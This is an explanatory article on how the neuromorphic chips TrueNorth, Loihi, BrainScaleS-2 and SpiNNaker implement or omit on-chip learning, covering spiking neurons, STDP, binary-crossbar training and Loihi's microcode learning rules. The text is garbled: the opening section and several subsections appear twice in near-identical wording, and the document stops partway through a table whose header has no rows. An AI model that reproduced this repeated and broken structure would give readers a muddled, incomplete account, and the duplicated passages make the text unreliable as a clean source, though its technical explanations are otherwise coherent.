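# On-chip learning in neuromorphic processors: how TrueNorth, Loihi, BrainScaleS-2 and SpiNNaker implement it, omit it or turn it off

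## Spiking networks, synaptic learning and the four chips

A neuromorphic processor is a chip that runs networks of spiking neurons, simple units that imitate nerve cells and signal to one another with brief pulses. The chip stores the strength of each connection between neurons as a number, and these numbers largely determine how the network responds to input. Engineers can calculate the numbers on another computer and load them onto the chip, or they can design the chip to adjust them itself while the network runs. The research chips TrueNorth (IBM), Loihi (Intel), BrainScaleS-2 (Heidelberg University) and SpiNNaker (University of Manchester) each take a different approach.

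### Neurons, synapses and weights

A spiking neuron keeps a running total, which engineers call its membrane potential by analogy with nerve cells. Incoming spikes raise or lower the total. When the total reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike of its own and the total resets. Esser, Merolla and colleagues (2016), in *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing*, write the version that runs on TrueNorth as

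V(t+1) = V(t) + Σ xᵢ(t)·wᵢ + L

where V is the membrane potential, t counts time steps (typically 1,000 per second), xᵢ is 1 if input i has just spiked and 0 if it has not, and L is a constant drift, the "leak". The remaining term, wᵢ, is the synaptic weight. A synapse is the connection from one neuron to another, and its weight is the stored number that sets how strongly a spike from the sending (presynaptic) neuron affects the receiving (postsynaptic) one. A negative weight pushes the receiving neuron away from firing.

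Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 120, a leak of −5 and two inputs with weights 50 and 30. Its total starts at 0. The first input spikes, and the total rises to 45. No spikes arrive in the next step, so the leak lowers it to 40. Then both inputs spike together and the total reaches 115, which is too low for the neuron to fire. A slightly larger weight on the first input would have made it fire.

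Weights far outnumber neurons. A TrueNorth core, one of the identical blocks that make up the chip, has 256 neurons and 256 input lines, with a possible synapse at each of the 65,536 crossings. A conventional processor would keep the weights in a separate memory and fetch them as needed. *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* (Yousefzadeh, 2025) identifies this movement of data as the main use of power in most computing platforms. Neuromorphic designers therefore usually place the memory next to the circuits that use it. They also make the chip event-driven, so a circuit works only when a spike arrives.

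This arrangement, chosen to save energy, also makes on-chip learning plausible. The circuits that handle an arriving spike already look up the weight, and the same core produces the receiving neuron's spikes. The weight and the timing of both neurons' activity are therefore available in one place, and the core only needs an added mechanism to calculate a new weight and write it back. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* attributes that chip's fast, energy-efficient learning to this closeness of update logic and synaptic memory.

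## Spiking networks, synaptic learning and the four chips

A neuromorphic processor is a chip that runs networks of spiking neurons, simple units that imitate nerve cells by sending one another brief pulses. The chip stores the strength of each connection between neurons as a number, and these numbers largely determine what the network does with its input. Engineers can calculate the numbers on another computer and load them onto the chip, or they can build the chip so that its own circuits adjust them while the network runs. Four well-known research chips each take a different approach: IBM's TrueNorth, Intel's Loihi, Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS-2 and the University of Manchester's SpiNNaker.

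### Neurons, synapses and weights

A spiking neuron keeps a running total, which engineers call its membrane potential by analogy with nerve cells. Incoming spikes raise or lower the total. When it reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike of its own and the total resets. Esser, Merolla and colleagues (2016), in *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing*, write the version that runs on TrueNorth as

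V(t+1) = V(t) + Σ xᵢ(t)·wᵢ + L

where V is the membrane potential, t counts time steps (typically 1,000 per second), xᵢ is 1 if input i has just spiked and 0 if it has not, and L is a constant drift, the "leak". The remaining term, wᵢ, is the synaptic weight. A synapse is the connection from one neuron to another, and its weight is the stored number that sets how strongly a spike from the sending (presynaptic) neuron affects the receiving (postsynaptic) one. A negative weight pushes the receiving neuron away from firing.

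Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 120, a leak of −5 per step and two inputs with weights of 50 and 30. Its total starts at 0. The first input spikes, and the total rises to 45. Nothing arrives in the next step, so the leak lowers it to 40. Then both inputs spike together and the total reaches 115, just short of the threshold, so the neuron doesn't fire. A slightly larger weight on the first input would have made it fire.

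Weights far outnumber neurons. A TrueNorth core, one of the identical blocks that make up the chip, has 256 neurons and 256 input lines, with a possible synapse at each of the 65,536 crossings. A conventional processor would keep the weights in a separate memory and fetch them as needed. *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* (Yousefzadeh, 2025) identifies this movement of data as the main consumer of power in most computing platforms. Neuromorphic designers therefore usually place the memory next to the circuits that use it. They also make the chip event-driven, meaning a circuit works only when a spike arrives.

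Storing weights close to the circuits that use them saves energy and also makes learning on the chip plausible. The circuits that handle an arriving spike already look up the weight, and the same core produces the receiving neuron's spikes, so the weight and the timing of both neurons' activity are available in one place. The core then needs only a way to calculate a new weight and write it back. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) attributes the speed and energy efficiency of learning on Intel's second-generation chip to this closeness of update logic and synaptic memory.

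Storing weights close to the neurons is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for on-chip learning, though. TrueNorth has its weights beside its neurons but no circuit that updates them. SpiNNaker keeps its weights in a separate memory chip and still runs learning rules. *A framework for plasticity implementation on the SpiNNaker neural architecture* (Galluppi, Lagorce and colleagues, 2015) describes this as awkward because a processor can access a weight only briefly, after a spike triggers its transfer from that memory.

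### Plasticity and the timing of spikes

Synaptic plasticity is a change in synaptic weights, or in other stored synapse variables, caused by the network's own activity. The term comes from neuroscience, where researchers consider plasticity the biological substrate of learning and memory (Morrison, Diesmann and Gerstner, 2008, *Phenomenological models of synaptic plasticity based on spike timing*). The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron repeatedly takes part in making the receiving neuron fire.

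Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP, turns that idea into a rule about the order and spacing of spikes. An input spike that comes just before an output spike may have helped to cause it, so the rule raises the weight. An input spike that comes just after cannot have helped, so the rule lowers it. In the laboratory protocol that Sjöström and Gerstner (2010), in *Spike-timing dependent plasticity*, describe, experimenters repeat such a pairing 50 to 100 times and then measure how much the synapse's effect on the receiving cell has changed. The usual formula, for one pair of spikes, is

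Δw = A+ · exp(−Δt/τ) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A− · exp(Δt/τ) if Δt < 0

Here Δt is the time of the output spike minus the time of the input spike, A+ and A− set the largest possible increase and decrease, and the time constant τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the spikes move apart. Many versions use different time constants for the two branches. This rule is called "pair-based" STDP because the total change is the sum over pairs of one input and one output spike.

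For example, a synapse starts with a weight of 50, with A+ = A− = 8 and τ = 20 ms. An input spike arrives at 10 ms, the receiving neuron fires at 15 ms, and a second input spike arrives at 40 ms. The first input spike precedes the output spike by 5 ms, so the weight rises by 8·exp(−5/20) = 6.23. The second follows it by 25 ms, so the weight falls by 8·exp(−25/20) = 2.29, to 53.94. In the earlier example, that change on the first input would have raised the total from 115 to about 123, past the threshold, and the neuron would have fired.

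To apply the formula literally, a chip would have to keep a list of past spike times. It can instead keep two traces, one for the input neuron and one for the output neuron. A trace is a stored value, usually decaying, that records a neuron's recent spikes for use by a learning rule. In the example, the input neuron's trace jumps to 1 at 10 ms and has decayed to 0.7788 when the output spike comes at 15 ms; multiplying by 8 gives the increase of 6.23. The output spike sets the output neuron's trace to 1, which has decayed to 0.2865 when the next input spike comes at 40 ms; multiplying by 8 gives the decrease of 2.29.

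The designer must also decide what happens when a neuron spikes again before its trace has decayed. Suppose the receiving neuron also fired at 45 ms. If the input trace accumulates, both earlier input spikes count and the weight rises by 7.62. If each new spike resets the trace to 1, only the latest counts and the weight rises by 6.23. Sjöström and Gerstner call these all-to-all and nearest-neighbour interaction. The two schemes give the same result for the original three spikes.

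Weights also need limits. With hard bounds, the rule works unchanged until the weight reaches its minimum or maximum and then stops. With soft bounds, increases shrink as the weight approaches its maximum. Hardware also limits precision, because a small memory can hold only a limited set of values. BrainScaleS-2 has 6 bits per weight, enough for 64 levels, so it cannot store 53.94 exactly, and the nearest whole number is 54.

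Nobody has found a single correct version of STDP. Sjöström and Gerstner point out that the pair-based formula predicts that synapses strengthen less when pairings repeat faster than about 25 times a second, whereas experiments show that they strengthen more. Counting triplets of spikes (two output, one input) corrects this but requires another trace. Galluppi and colleagues add that learning rules in nature differ by species, receptor type and neuron type. This is a problem for chip designers because a rule built into circuitry is hard to revise.

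STDP also takes no account of whether the network's output was good. *Scalable Learning in Structured Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks without Backpropagation* (2026) judges it insufficient on its own for supervised learning, where the network must match correct answers. A common remedy is to make each weight change depend on a third factor, such as reward, as well as on the activity of the two connected neurons. Since reward tends to come late, each synapse can keep an eligibility trace, a fading record of the weight changes that its recent spikes would otherwise have caused. If the synapse above held its net change of +3.94 in such a trace, a reward of 1 arriving before any decay would raise the weight from 50 to 53.94, a reward of 0 would leave it at 50, and a punishment of −1 would lower it to 46.06. Three-factor rules are only a partial remedy, and *Spiking Neural Networks for Communication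 Systems* (2026) describes them as heuristic and slow to converge.

### Where the new weights come from

Backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks, is a major alternative to learning rules that run at each synapse. It compares the network's output with the desired output, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly. This calculation needs information from the whole network, which is not available at a single synapse.

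Offline training means computing the weights on another computer before loading them onto the chip. Esser and colleagues trained networks for TrueNorth this way on graphics processors. Their networks used only the weights −1, 0 and 1, but during training the software kept a high-precision hidden value for each weight, so that many small adjustments could accumulate before the weight changed from one level to another. A compiler then turned the finished weights into a configuration file for the chip, which never had to hold the hidden values.

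In chip-in-the-loop training, the chip runs the network and an outside computer, the host, calculates new weights and writes them back. The cycle repeats many times. This has a particular attraction for analog chips, whose circuits differ slightly from one to the next, because the calculation can start from what that individual chip actually did. Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022), in *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity*, report training of this sort, in which a program on the chip samples the neurons' membrane voltages during a run and stores them for the learning calculation. (They use "in-the-loop" more broadly, for any series of runs in which one depends on another.)

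In on-chip learning, circuits or processors on the chip calculate the new synaptic weights while the network runs. A host may still load the network, choose the learning rule and supply the reward. A program on the BrainScaleS-2 processor that computes an STDP update and changes the weight therefore counts as on-chip learning, but the sampling program on the same processor does not.

### Three ways for a function to be missing

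The phrase "does not learn" can describe chips in quite different physical situations. Fixed silicon is circuitry that is present or absent from manufacture, and no later setting can change it. If a chip has no circuit that can calculate weight changes, adding one requires a new chip.

Firmware is a program loaded into a processor on the chip, and the term includes programs that carry out plasticity. A chip with a capable processor will not learn if nobody has loaded a learning program. SpiNNaker is the clearest example among the four, since its processors run both neuron models and learning rules as software.

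A configuration setting is a value in rewritable memory or a register (a small storage cell inside a circuit) that selects what an existing circuit does. Such a setting can apply to a single synapse. According to *Adaptive Extreme Edge Computing for Wearable Devices* (2020), every synapse on ODIN, a small digital research chip, has a 3-bit weight and one further bit that enables or disables plasticity. The chip can therefore use weights trained offline or learn new ones on-chip, and plasticity can be enabled at one synapse and disabled at its neighbour.

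The categories overlap in a working system. Firmware runs on a processor that is itself fixed in silicon, and a learning program can check a setting before it changes anything. Weights are frozen if no on-chip process is currently set to change them, whichever of these arrangements is the reason.

### The four chips

The table gives launch years for TrueNorth and Loihi, and the year of a widely used technical description for BrainScaleS-2 and SpiNNaker. The TrueNorth figures come from IBM's launch post, *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* (2014), and the Loihi figures from WikiChip's *Loihi*. Pehle and colleagues describe BrainScaleS-2, and Galluppi and colleagues describe SpiNNaker.

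| Chip | Maker | Year | Circuits | Size | Where learning happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | IBM | 2014 | Digital | 4,096 cores, 1 million neurons, 256 million synapses | Off the chip |
| Loihi | Intel | 2018 | Digital | 128 cores, 131,072 neurons, 130 million synapses | In a dedicated learning engine in each core |
| BrainScaleS-2 | Heidelberg University | 2022 | Analog neurons and synapses, digital processors | 512 neurons, 131,072 synapses | In two embedded processors that read analog sensors |
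| SpiNNaker | University of Manchester | 2012 | Digital | 18 general-purpose cores per chip; neuron count depends on the software | In ordinary programs on those cores |

The chips can't be ranked by size alone. BrainScaleS-2 is much smaller than TrueNorth, but its circuits run a thousand times faster than the biology they imitate, and its designers regard it as a building block for larger systems. The University of Manchester designed SpiNNaker to scale to 60,000 chips.

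*A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) lists on-chip learning as "no" for TrueNorth and "yes" for the other three chips. That is accurate, but the designers of those three disagree with one another nearly as much as they disagree with TrueNorth's designers at IBM. All four groups differ on where to calculate weight changes and how much of that calculation to build into the hardware when the best learning rule is still unknown.

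In *Loihi*, Intel's Davies (2018) singled out programmable learning rules as the most important of the chip's new features. Pehle and colleagues consider Loihi's programmability too narrow because it allows only microcode at each synapse (short instructions that tell a fixed circuit which operations to perform), and they want learning programs with more complex control. Galluppi and colleagues favour an even more software-based approach and argue for testing many hypotheses about plasticity before committing to any one hardware implementation. Yousefzadeh notes, however, that a general-purpose design may need more silicon than a dedicated one. IBM's team was also open to on-chip learning and, in its 2014 launch post, envisaged adding synaptic plasticity to the cores in a later generation of chips.

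## Leaving learning out of the chip: IBM's TrueNorth

IBM built TrueNorth to run networks that another computer has already trained. The chip has no circuit that changes a weight in response to spikes, although IBM had shown three years before the launch that it could build one.

### From crossbar bit to synaptic weight

Each TrueNorth core connects its 256 input lines to its 256 neurons through a crossbar, a grid of memory cells with one cell for each pair of line and neuron. Each cell holds one bit. A spike on the line affects the neuron if the bit is 1 and has no effect if it is 0.

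One bit can't store a weight of 50, so the strength has to come from somewhere else. The programmer gives every input line one of four types, and gives every neuron a table of four whole numbers between −255 and 255, one for each type. When a spike arrives, the core uses the line's type to pick a number from the neuron's table. In the notation of *TrueHappiness* (2016), which covers emotion recognition on the chip, the total input to neuron j in one time step is

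Σ Aᵢ(t) · wᵢⱼ · sⱼ(Gᵢ)

where Aᵢ(t) is 1 if line i carries a spike, wᵢⱼ is the crossbar bit, Gᵢ is the line's type and sⱼ(Gᵢ) is neuron j's table entry for that type. The effective synaptic weight is the bit multiplied by the table entry.

The neuron in the earlier example had inputs with weights of 50 and 30. To reproduce it, a programmer would make one line type 1 and the other type 2, put 50 and 30 in the first two places of the neuron's table, and set both crossbar bits to 1.

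Esser, Appuswamy and colleagues (2015) report in *Backpropagation for Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing* that this scheme takes 1 bit of memory per synapse, plus 0.15 bits for the tables and types. Separate 9-bit weights at every crossing would take nearly eight times as much. But a neuron must treat all lines of one type alike. It can't give one line a weight of 50 and another 54 unless the two lines have different types, and there are only four types for 256 lines.

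### One tick of the core

TrueNorth works in time steps called ticks, normally 1 ms long. The University of Utah's *Spiking Networks Architecture*, a lecture based on IBM's design papers, describes what happens in each one. A scheduler stores arriving spikes in a small grid that records the line and tick in which each is due. A controller then takes the spikes due in the current tick and goes through the 256 neurons one at a time. For each neuron, it reads a 410-bit word from memory containing the neuron's 256 crossbar bits, four table entries, leak, threshold, current potential and the address it sends spikes to.

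Wherever an input line has a spike and the crossbar bit is 1, the controller signals the neuron circuit to add the matching table entry to the neuron's potential. The circuit then applies the leak and compares the result with the threshold. If the neuron fires, a router carries the spike to one input line of one core, anywhere on the chip, where it takes effect 1 to 15 ticks later. The new potential carries over to the next tick.

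No step in this sequence changes a crossbar bit or a table entry. Indiveri and Liu (2015) state in *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* that the synapses have no plasticity mechanism and so cannot learn online. The three spikes that moved a weight from 50 to 53.94 in the earlier STDP example would leave it at 50 on TrueNorth. The storage scheme is also poorly suited to such an update, because rounding the weight up to 54 in the neuron's table would change every active connection of that type onto the neuron, including those from lines that had not spiked.

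### The two cores of 2011

IBM's researchers presented two small cores at the same conference in September 2011. Both were built in IBM's 45 nm process and had 256 digital neurons, binary synapses and a crossbar, but only one could learn on-chip.

Seo, Brezzo and colleagues (2011) described the learning core in *A 45nm CMOS neuromorphic chip with a scalable architecture for learning*. They listed three obstacles to learning in silicon, including the "enormous area overhead of learning circuits", which grows with the number of synapses. If each synapse had its own learning circuit, a core with 64K synapses would need 64K of them. Their design shares the circuits, so their number grows only with the number of neurons.

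But sharing requires memory that can be accessed quickly by both row and column. The crossbar has a row for each input line and a column for each neuron. When an input spike arrives, STDP has to weaken that line's synapses onto neurons that fired recently, which are all in one row. When a neuron fires, STDP has to strengthen its synapses from lines that spiked recently, which are all in one column. In the example, the output spike at 15 ms therefore requires access to a column, and the input spike at 40 ms requires access to a row. Ordinary on-chip memory (SRAM) can access many cells in a row at once but has to go through a column one row at a time, which here takes 256 separate operations.

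Seo and colleagues therefore designed "transposable" memory, which the learning circuits can access in either direction. Each cell has eight transistors instead of the usual six, plus a second set of wires, so the memory takes more area. The synapses were also binary, and a single bit cannot store the small changes in the STDP formula. The core therefore used a stochastic version of the rule, in which spike timing affects the chance that a synapse switches on or off. It performed pattern classification, recognition and associative memory tasks using this rule.

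The other core had no learning circuits. Merolla, Arthur and colleagues gave it 1,024 input lines, and therefore four times as many synapses as the learning core, and reported in *A Digital Neurosynaptic Core using Embedded Crossbar Memory* (2011) that it used 45 picojoules per spike. To demonstrate it, they trained a restricted Boltzmann machine (a type of neural network) offline to recognise handwritten digits and copied the weights onto the chip. The fourfold difference in synapses can't be attributed to the learning circuits alone, because the two designs differ in other ways too.

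TrueNorth descends from the core without learning, which Esser and colleagues call its prototype in their 2016 paper. Modha, who led the project, wrote that the team focused on minimising the product of power, area and delay in a system that existing technology could produce. By his account, the team cut the 2011 core's area 15-fold and its power 100-fold before tiling 4,096 copies onto one chip.

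It is reasonable to infer that IBM dropped learning to meet those goals. Transposable memory needs larger cells, and the crossbar takes up more than 60% of each neuron's 410-bit word, so larger cells would have made the whole core noticeably bigger. The inference is weakened by Seo and colleagues' design, which was meant to remove most of the area overhead. IBM therefore already had at least a partial solution when it chose the other core.

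Nothing suggests that IBM objected to on-chip learning in principle. The 2014 launch post proposed adding it to a later generation, and another IBM group was still working on it a year later. *NVM neuromorphic core with 64k-cell (256-by-256) phase change memory synaptic array* (2015) describes a core with on-chip STDP and a synaptic array the same size as TrueNorth's. The core stores its synapses in phase-change memory, a material whose electrical resistance the circuit can alter. Each cell has separate paths for running the network and for learning, so the core can do both at once.

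### Training a network for on/off synapses

Because TrueNorth doesn't learn on the chip, its performance depends on how well offline training handles the crossbar. Backpropagation relies on small adjustments, but each connection in the crossbar is a bit that can only be 0 or 1.

Esser and colleagues got around this in 2015 by training probabilities instead of bits. They fixed the table entries in advance, half of them at +1 and half at −1 for each neuron, and left them alone. For each synapse the training software then kept a number c̃ between 0 and 1, the probability that the synapse would be on in the finished chip. It treated spikes in the same way, with x̃ as the probability that an input spikes. A neuron with many inputs then receives a total that follows roughly a bell curve, with mean and variance

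μ = b + Σ x̃ᵢ·c̃ᵢ·sᵢ

σ² = Σ x̃ᵢ·c̃ᵢ·(1 − x̃ᵢ·c̃ᵢ)·sᵢ²

where b is a constant bias and sᵢ is +1 or −1. The probability that the neuron fires is the share of the curve that lies above the threshold, which they set at zero.

This probability changes smoothly, as backpropagation requires. Suppose μ and σ are both 5, so the neuron's firing probability is 84.1%. One input spikes every time and has a strength of +1, and training raises its connection probability from 0.5 to 0.6. The mean rises to 5.1 and the firing probability to about 84.6%. The software can measure such small effects at every synapse, work out which changes reduce the error, and repeat.

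When training ends, the software draws a random number for each synapse and sets its bit on or off according to the trained probability. One set of draws gives a rough copy of the trained network. Repeating the process gives more copies, and averaging their outputs cancels much of the randomness. A synapse with a trained probability of 0.9 will be on in about 58 of 64 copies.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, this method reached 99.42% accuracy with 64 copies of a 30-core network, which took 1,920 cores and 108 microjoules per image. A single copy of a 5-core network scored 92.7% and used 0.268 microjoules per image. The more accurate setup used about 400 times the energy for a gain of 6.7 percentage points. Both ran on a real chip at 1,000 images per second, and the energy figures include leakage from only the cores in use, not the whole chip. In 2015 the higher score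 was the best MNIST result for any network of spiking neurons, but MNIST was already an easy test.

*Improving energy efficiency and classification accuracy of neuromorphic chips* (2016) removed the random draw by extending the method to learn the crossbar bits directly. In the same year, Esser and colleagues instead used the three-valued weights (−1, 0 and 1) and hidden high-precision values described in the previous section. TrueNorth doesn't support three-valued weights directly, so they sent each signal to a core on two input lines, the first of type 1 and the second of type 2. Every neuron's table had +1 for type 1 and −1 for type 2. Turning on the synapse from the first line gives a weight of +1, turning on the synapse from the second gives −1, and turning on neither gives 0.

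They also kept weights from flipping back and forth during training when their hidden values hovered around 0.5. A weight changes from 0 to 1 only when its hidden value reaches 0.6, and changes back only when the value falls to 0.4.

Esser and colleagues used this method to train convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition, on eight datasets. Networks that fitted on one chip processed roughly 1,200 to 2,600 frames per second using 25 to 275 mW. The table gives the individual results; its speed and power columns are for the single-chip networks.

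| Dataset | Accuracy, one chip | Accuracy, best TrueNorth network | Best other method then | Frames per second | Power (mW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (objects, 10 classes) | 83.41% | 89.32% | 91.73% | 1,249 | 204.4 |
| CIFAR100 (objects, 100 classes) | 55.64% | 65.48% | 65.43% | 1,526 | 207.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.66% | 97.46% | 98.08% | 2,526 | 256.5 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 96.50% | 97.21% | 99.46% | 1,615 | 200.6 |
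| Flickr-Logos32 (company logos) | 85.70% | 90.39% | 93.70% | 1,775 | 171.7 |
| VAD (speech present or absent) | 95.42% | 97.00% | 95.00% | 1,539 | 26.1 |
| TIMIT (speech sounds, boundaries given) | 79.16% | 81.96% | 83.30% | 2,610 | 142.6 |
| TIMIT (speech sounds, no boundaries) | 71.17% | 73.46% | 72.10% | 2,107 | 165.9 |

One chip came within a few percent of the best methods on five of the eight benchmarks, which the paper's summary generously describes as almost all of them. On the two CIFAR datasets and the logos, it fell 8 to 10 points short. Networks too large for one chip ran only in simulation, because the hardware for connecting several chips wasn't ready. The power figures are for the chip alone and exclude the sensor, the conversion of images into spikes and communication with the chip. The results date from 2016, so they are of little use for comparing TrueNorth with current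 hardware.

### The case for a chip that only runs networks

The most obvious advantage of leaving out learning is density. A chip of 4.3 square centimetres holds 256 million synapses, all next to the neurons that use them. Each core has 12.75 KB of memory for its synapses, neurons and addresses, according to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019). If a core had to carry out the 2016 training method itself, it would also need to store a hidden value for every three-valued weight. A core has room for 32,768 such weights, because each takes two crossbar cells. At 32 bits each, the usual minimum precision in conventional networks, the hidden values would fill 128 KB, about 10 times the core's total memory. A simple rule such as Seo and colleagues' stochastic STDP needs no hidden values, but it did not produce results like those in the table.

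The usable density is lower than the nominal density, though. A crossbar has a cell at every crossing whether the network needs it or not, and Indiveri and Liu describe the unused ones as "dark silicon". The training methods also use up capacity. The three-valued scheme halves the number of weights a core can hold, and the best MNIST result relied on 64 near-copies of the same network.

The power figures are easier to believe. Esser and colleagues reported in 2015 that the whole chip drew 63 mW on a benchmark network that used all its million neurons. The crossbar helps keep power low because a spike crosses the chip once and then reaches up to 256 neurons inside the receiving core. *Spiking Optical Flow for Event-based Sensors Using IBM's TrueNorth Neurosynaptic System* (2017) reports that this reduces communication 256-fold compared with sending the spike to each neuron separately. However,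 a core that learns could also use a crossbar this way, and Seo and colleagues' did. The low power therefore supports IBM's overall design more than it supports the omission of learning.

Leaving learning out also makes the chip easier to predict. *A Digital Neurosynaptic Core Using Event-Driven QDI Circuits*, which describes the 2011 core without learning, reports "reliable and deterministic operation" that matches a software simulator one to one. Engineers can therefore test a network in software and expect the chip to do the same, which is also why simulated results for multi-chip networks were somewhat credible in 2016. A digital chip that learns can match a simulator too, but only if the simulator receives every input the chip has received since learning began, because each one may have changed the weights. If the weights are frozen, the simulator needs only the configuration file. TrueNorth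 does offer neurons with random behaviour, but it produces that behaviour with a pseudorandom number generator.

IBM's best argument for leaving learning out of TrueNorth may be that it could later change the training method without changing the chip. Its designers could not have made this argument when they wrote the specification in 2011, because convolutional networks returned to prominence only in 2012, as Esser and colleagues point out. TrueNorth could still run them because training was done in software on another machine. The same hardware ran networks based on sampled probabilities in 2015 and three-valued convolutional networks in 2016. A learning circuit designed in 2011 would probably have implemented some form of STDP, and it would have contributed nothing to either result.

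### What the chip gives up

The main objection to TrueNorth is that it can't adapt while in use. If a microphone ages, or a robot moves to a building with different lighting, the network keeps applying the weights that suited its training data. Indiveri and Liu also argue that without plasticity the chip only partially achieves the purpose of placing memory beside computation. Memories in a brain form in the same synapses that store them, whereas TrueNorth's synapses store weights computed elsewhere on a graphics processor. Computing those weights involves moving large amounts of data, which neuromorphic designers hope to avoid.

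To change a TrueNorth network, engineers retrain it offline, and the host then loads the new configuration onto the chip. This works well when conditions change slowly and one trained network can serve many identical chips. It also lets engineers test the new weights before anyone relies on them. The approach is poorly suited to a device that must adjust within seconds, has no connection to a larger computer, or must learn something specific to one user whose data should stay on the device. For those cases, IBM offered only the prospect of plasticity in a later chip.

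IBM's next major chip in this line, NorthPole, also lacks on-chip learning. IBM presented it in 2023. It keeps the weights in memory beside the computing circuits but runs conventional neural networks instead of spiking ones. It is an inference chip, meaning that it only runs networks trained elsewhere. In late 2025, IBM researchers described a research prototype that combined 288 NorthPole cards to serve language models, which were also trained offline.

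## A fixed learning circuit that runs programmable rules: Intel's Loihi and Loihi 2

Intel presented Loihi in 2018 with a learning circuit in every core. The circuit performs the arithmetic that many learning rules share, and users specify the rest of each rule in microcode, so the chip isn't limited to one version of STDP.

### Inside a Loihi core

Loihi has 128 neuromorphic cores and three small x86 processors, which configure the cores and translate ordinary data into spikes and back. Each core measures 480 by 860 micrometres, holds up to 1,024 neurons and has 128 KB of synaptic memory. On the floor plan that Davies showed in a 2018 talk, the learning engine is a separate block next to the synaptic memory.

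When a spike reaches a core, the core reads the weight and delay of each synapse on that input line. It adds each weight to the receiving neuron's input for the time step that the delay specifies. In every time step, the core also updates its neurons, compares them with their thresholds and sends out any new spikes. The learning engine changes the weights separately, by reading the same synaptic memory and writing new values back.

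Each synapse can store three variables, according to Davies's *Loihi Architecture overview* (2019). The weight takes 1 to 9 bits. The delay takes up to 6 bits and sets how many time steps pass before a spike takes effect. The tag takes up to 8 bits and has no direct effect on the receiving neuron, but a learning rule can use it to store intermediate results. The learning engine can change all three, so a network on Loihi can learn both the timing and the strength of a spike's effect.

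These variables share each core's 128 KB of memory, which is about one million bits. Intel's figure of 128 million synapses per chip comes to one million per core, so the chip can reach it only with one-bit weights, no delays and no tags. A synapse with all three variables at full size needs 23 bits, so a core can hold at most about 45,600 of them, and fewer once it also stores which neuron each one leads to.

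The engine also reads traces, which are decaying records of recent spikes. Loihi keeps two for the sending neuron, x₁ and x₂, and three for the receiving neuron, y₁, y₂ and y₃. The user sets how much a spike adds to each trace and how quickly the trace decays. In Davies's illustration, one trace on each side has a time constant of 20 steps, which suits STDP. Another has a time constant of 200 steps, so it roughly measures how often the neuron has been firing. Loihi also has a reward signal, r₁, which special spikes deliver to a chosen group of synapses. These spikes carry a graded value that can represent reward or punishment.

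The engine runs once per learning epoch rather than in every time step. An epoch lasts a programmable number of steps, and *Emulating Brain-like Rapid Learning in Neuromorphic Edge Computing* (2024) gives the range on the first Loihi as 0 to 63. During the epoch, the core only records spikes. At the end, the engine updates the traces and calculates the changes to the synapses. Intel's *Custom Learning Rules* (2021), a tutorial for its Lava programming framework, explains that this saves work and in theory doesn't change the result, provided each synapse has only one spike per epoch.

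The rules are stored in a small microcode memory inside the core. Each synapse has a profile number, which the engine uses to find the right instructions. Many synapses can therefore share one copy of a rule, and two groups of synapses on the same core can follow different rules. The user can change a rule by rewriting the microcode, without changing the circuit. Synapses can also be static, in which case the engine never updates them.

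### Rules made of sums and products

Every learning rule on Loihi has the form

new z = old z + Σᵢ Sᵢ · Πⱼ (Vᵢⱼ + Cᵢⱼ)

where z is the weight, delay or tag. Each V is a value that the engine can read, each C is a constant added to that value, and each S scales one whole product. The engine calculates the products, adds them up and adds the total to the old value of z. The table lists the values that a rule can use.

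| Symbol | Value |
|---|---|
| x₀, y₀ | 1 if the sending neuron (x₀) or receiving neuron (y₀) spiked during the epoch, otherwise 0 |
| x₁, x₂ | Traces of the sending neuron |
| y₁, y₂, y₃ | Traces of the receiving neuron |
| r₁ | Reward signal |
| W, D, T | This synapse's weight, delay and tag |
| sgn(W + C), sgn(D + C), sgn(T + C) | Sign of one of those variables after adding a constant |
| C | A constant |

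The engine evaluates a product containing x₀ only if the sending neuron spiked during the epoch, using the trace values at that spike. A product containing y₀ depends in the same way on the receiving neuron. For changes that should happen without any spike, such as slow decay, a third condition, u, makes the engine evaluate the product at regular intervals.

In this form, pair-based STDP is

new W = W − A₋·x₀·y₁ + A₊·x₁·y₀

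When an input spike arrives, x₀ is 1 and the rule lowers the weight in proportion to y₁, the trace of the receiving neuron's earlier spikes. When the receiving neuron fires, y₀ is 1 and the rule raises the weight in proportion to x₁.

More complicated rules need only more terms. Triplet STDP, which corrects the pair-based rule's wrong prediction about rapid pairings, needs a second output trace in the term that raises the weight. Davies writes one version as

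new W = W − A₋·x₀·y₁ + A₊·x₁·y₀·y₂ − B·W·y₃

The last term shrinks each weight in proportion to its size when the receiving neuron has been active, even if the synapse's own input has been silent. He also gives a rule for learning delays, with the factors (127 − x₁) and (127 − y₁). Since 127 is the highest value of a 7-bit trace, these factors are small when a spike is recent and large when it is old.

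### STDP with whole numbers

The earlier STDP example started with a weight of 50, with input spikes at 10 and 40 ms and an output spike at 15 ms. The largest possible change was 8 and the time constant was 20 ms. The exact formula gave a new weight of 53.94, which Loihi cannot store because its weights and traces are whole numbers.

To run the example on Loihi, we can treat one time step as 1 ms and set the learning epoch to 4 steps, the length that Intel's *Spike-timing Dependent Plasticity (STDP)* (2021) uses for its ready-made rule. Traces run from 0 to 127. If each spike adds 64 to its trace and both A₊ and A₋ are 1/8, the largest change from one pair of spikes is 64/8 = 8, as before. The weight is an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255.

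By step 15, the input trace has decayed from 64 to 49.84, which the example takes as 50. By step 40, the output trace has decayed from 64 to 18.34, which it takes as 18. The engine makes these calculations:

| End of epoch | Spike in the epoch | Change in weight | Result before rounding | Stored weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
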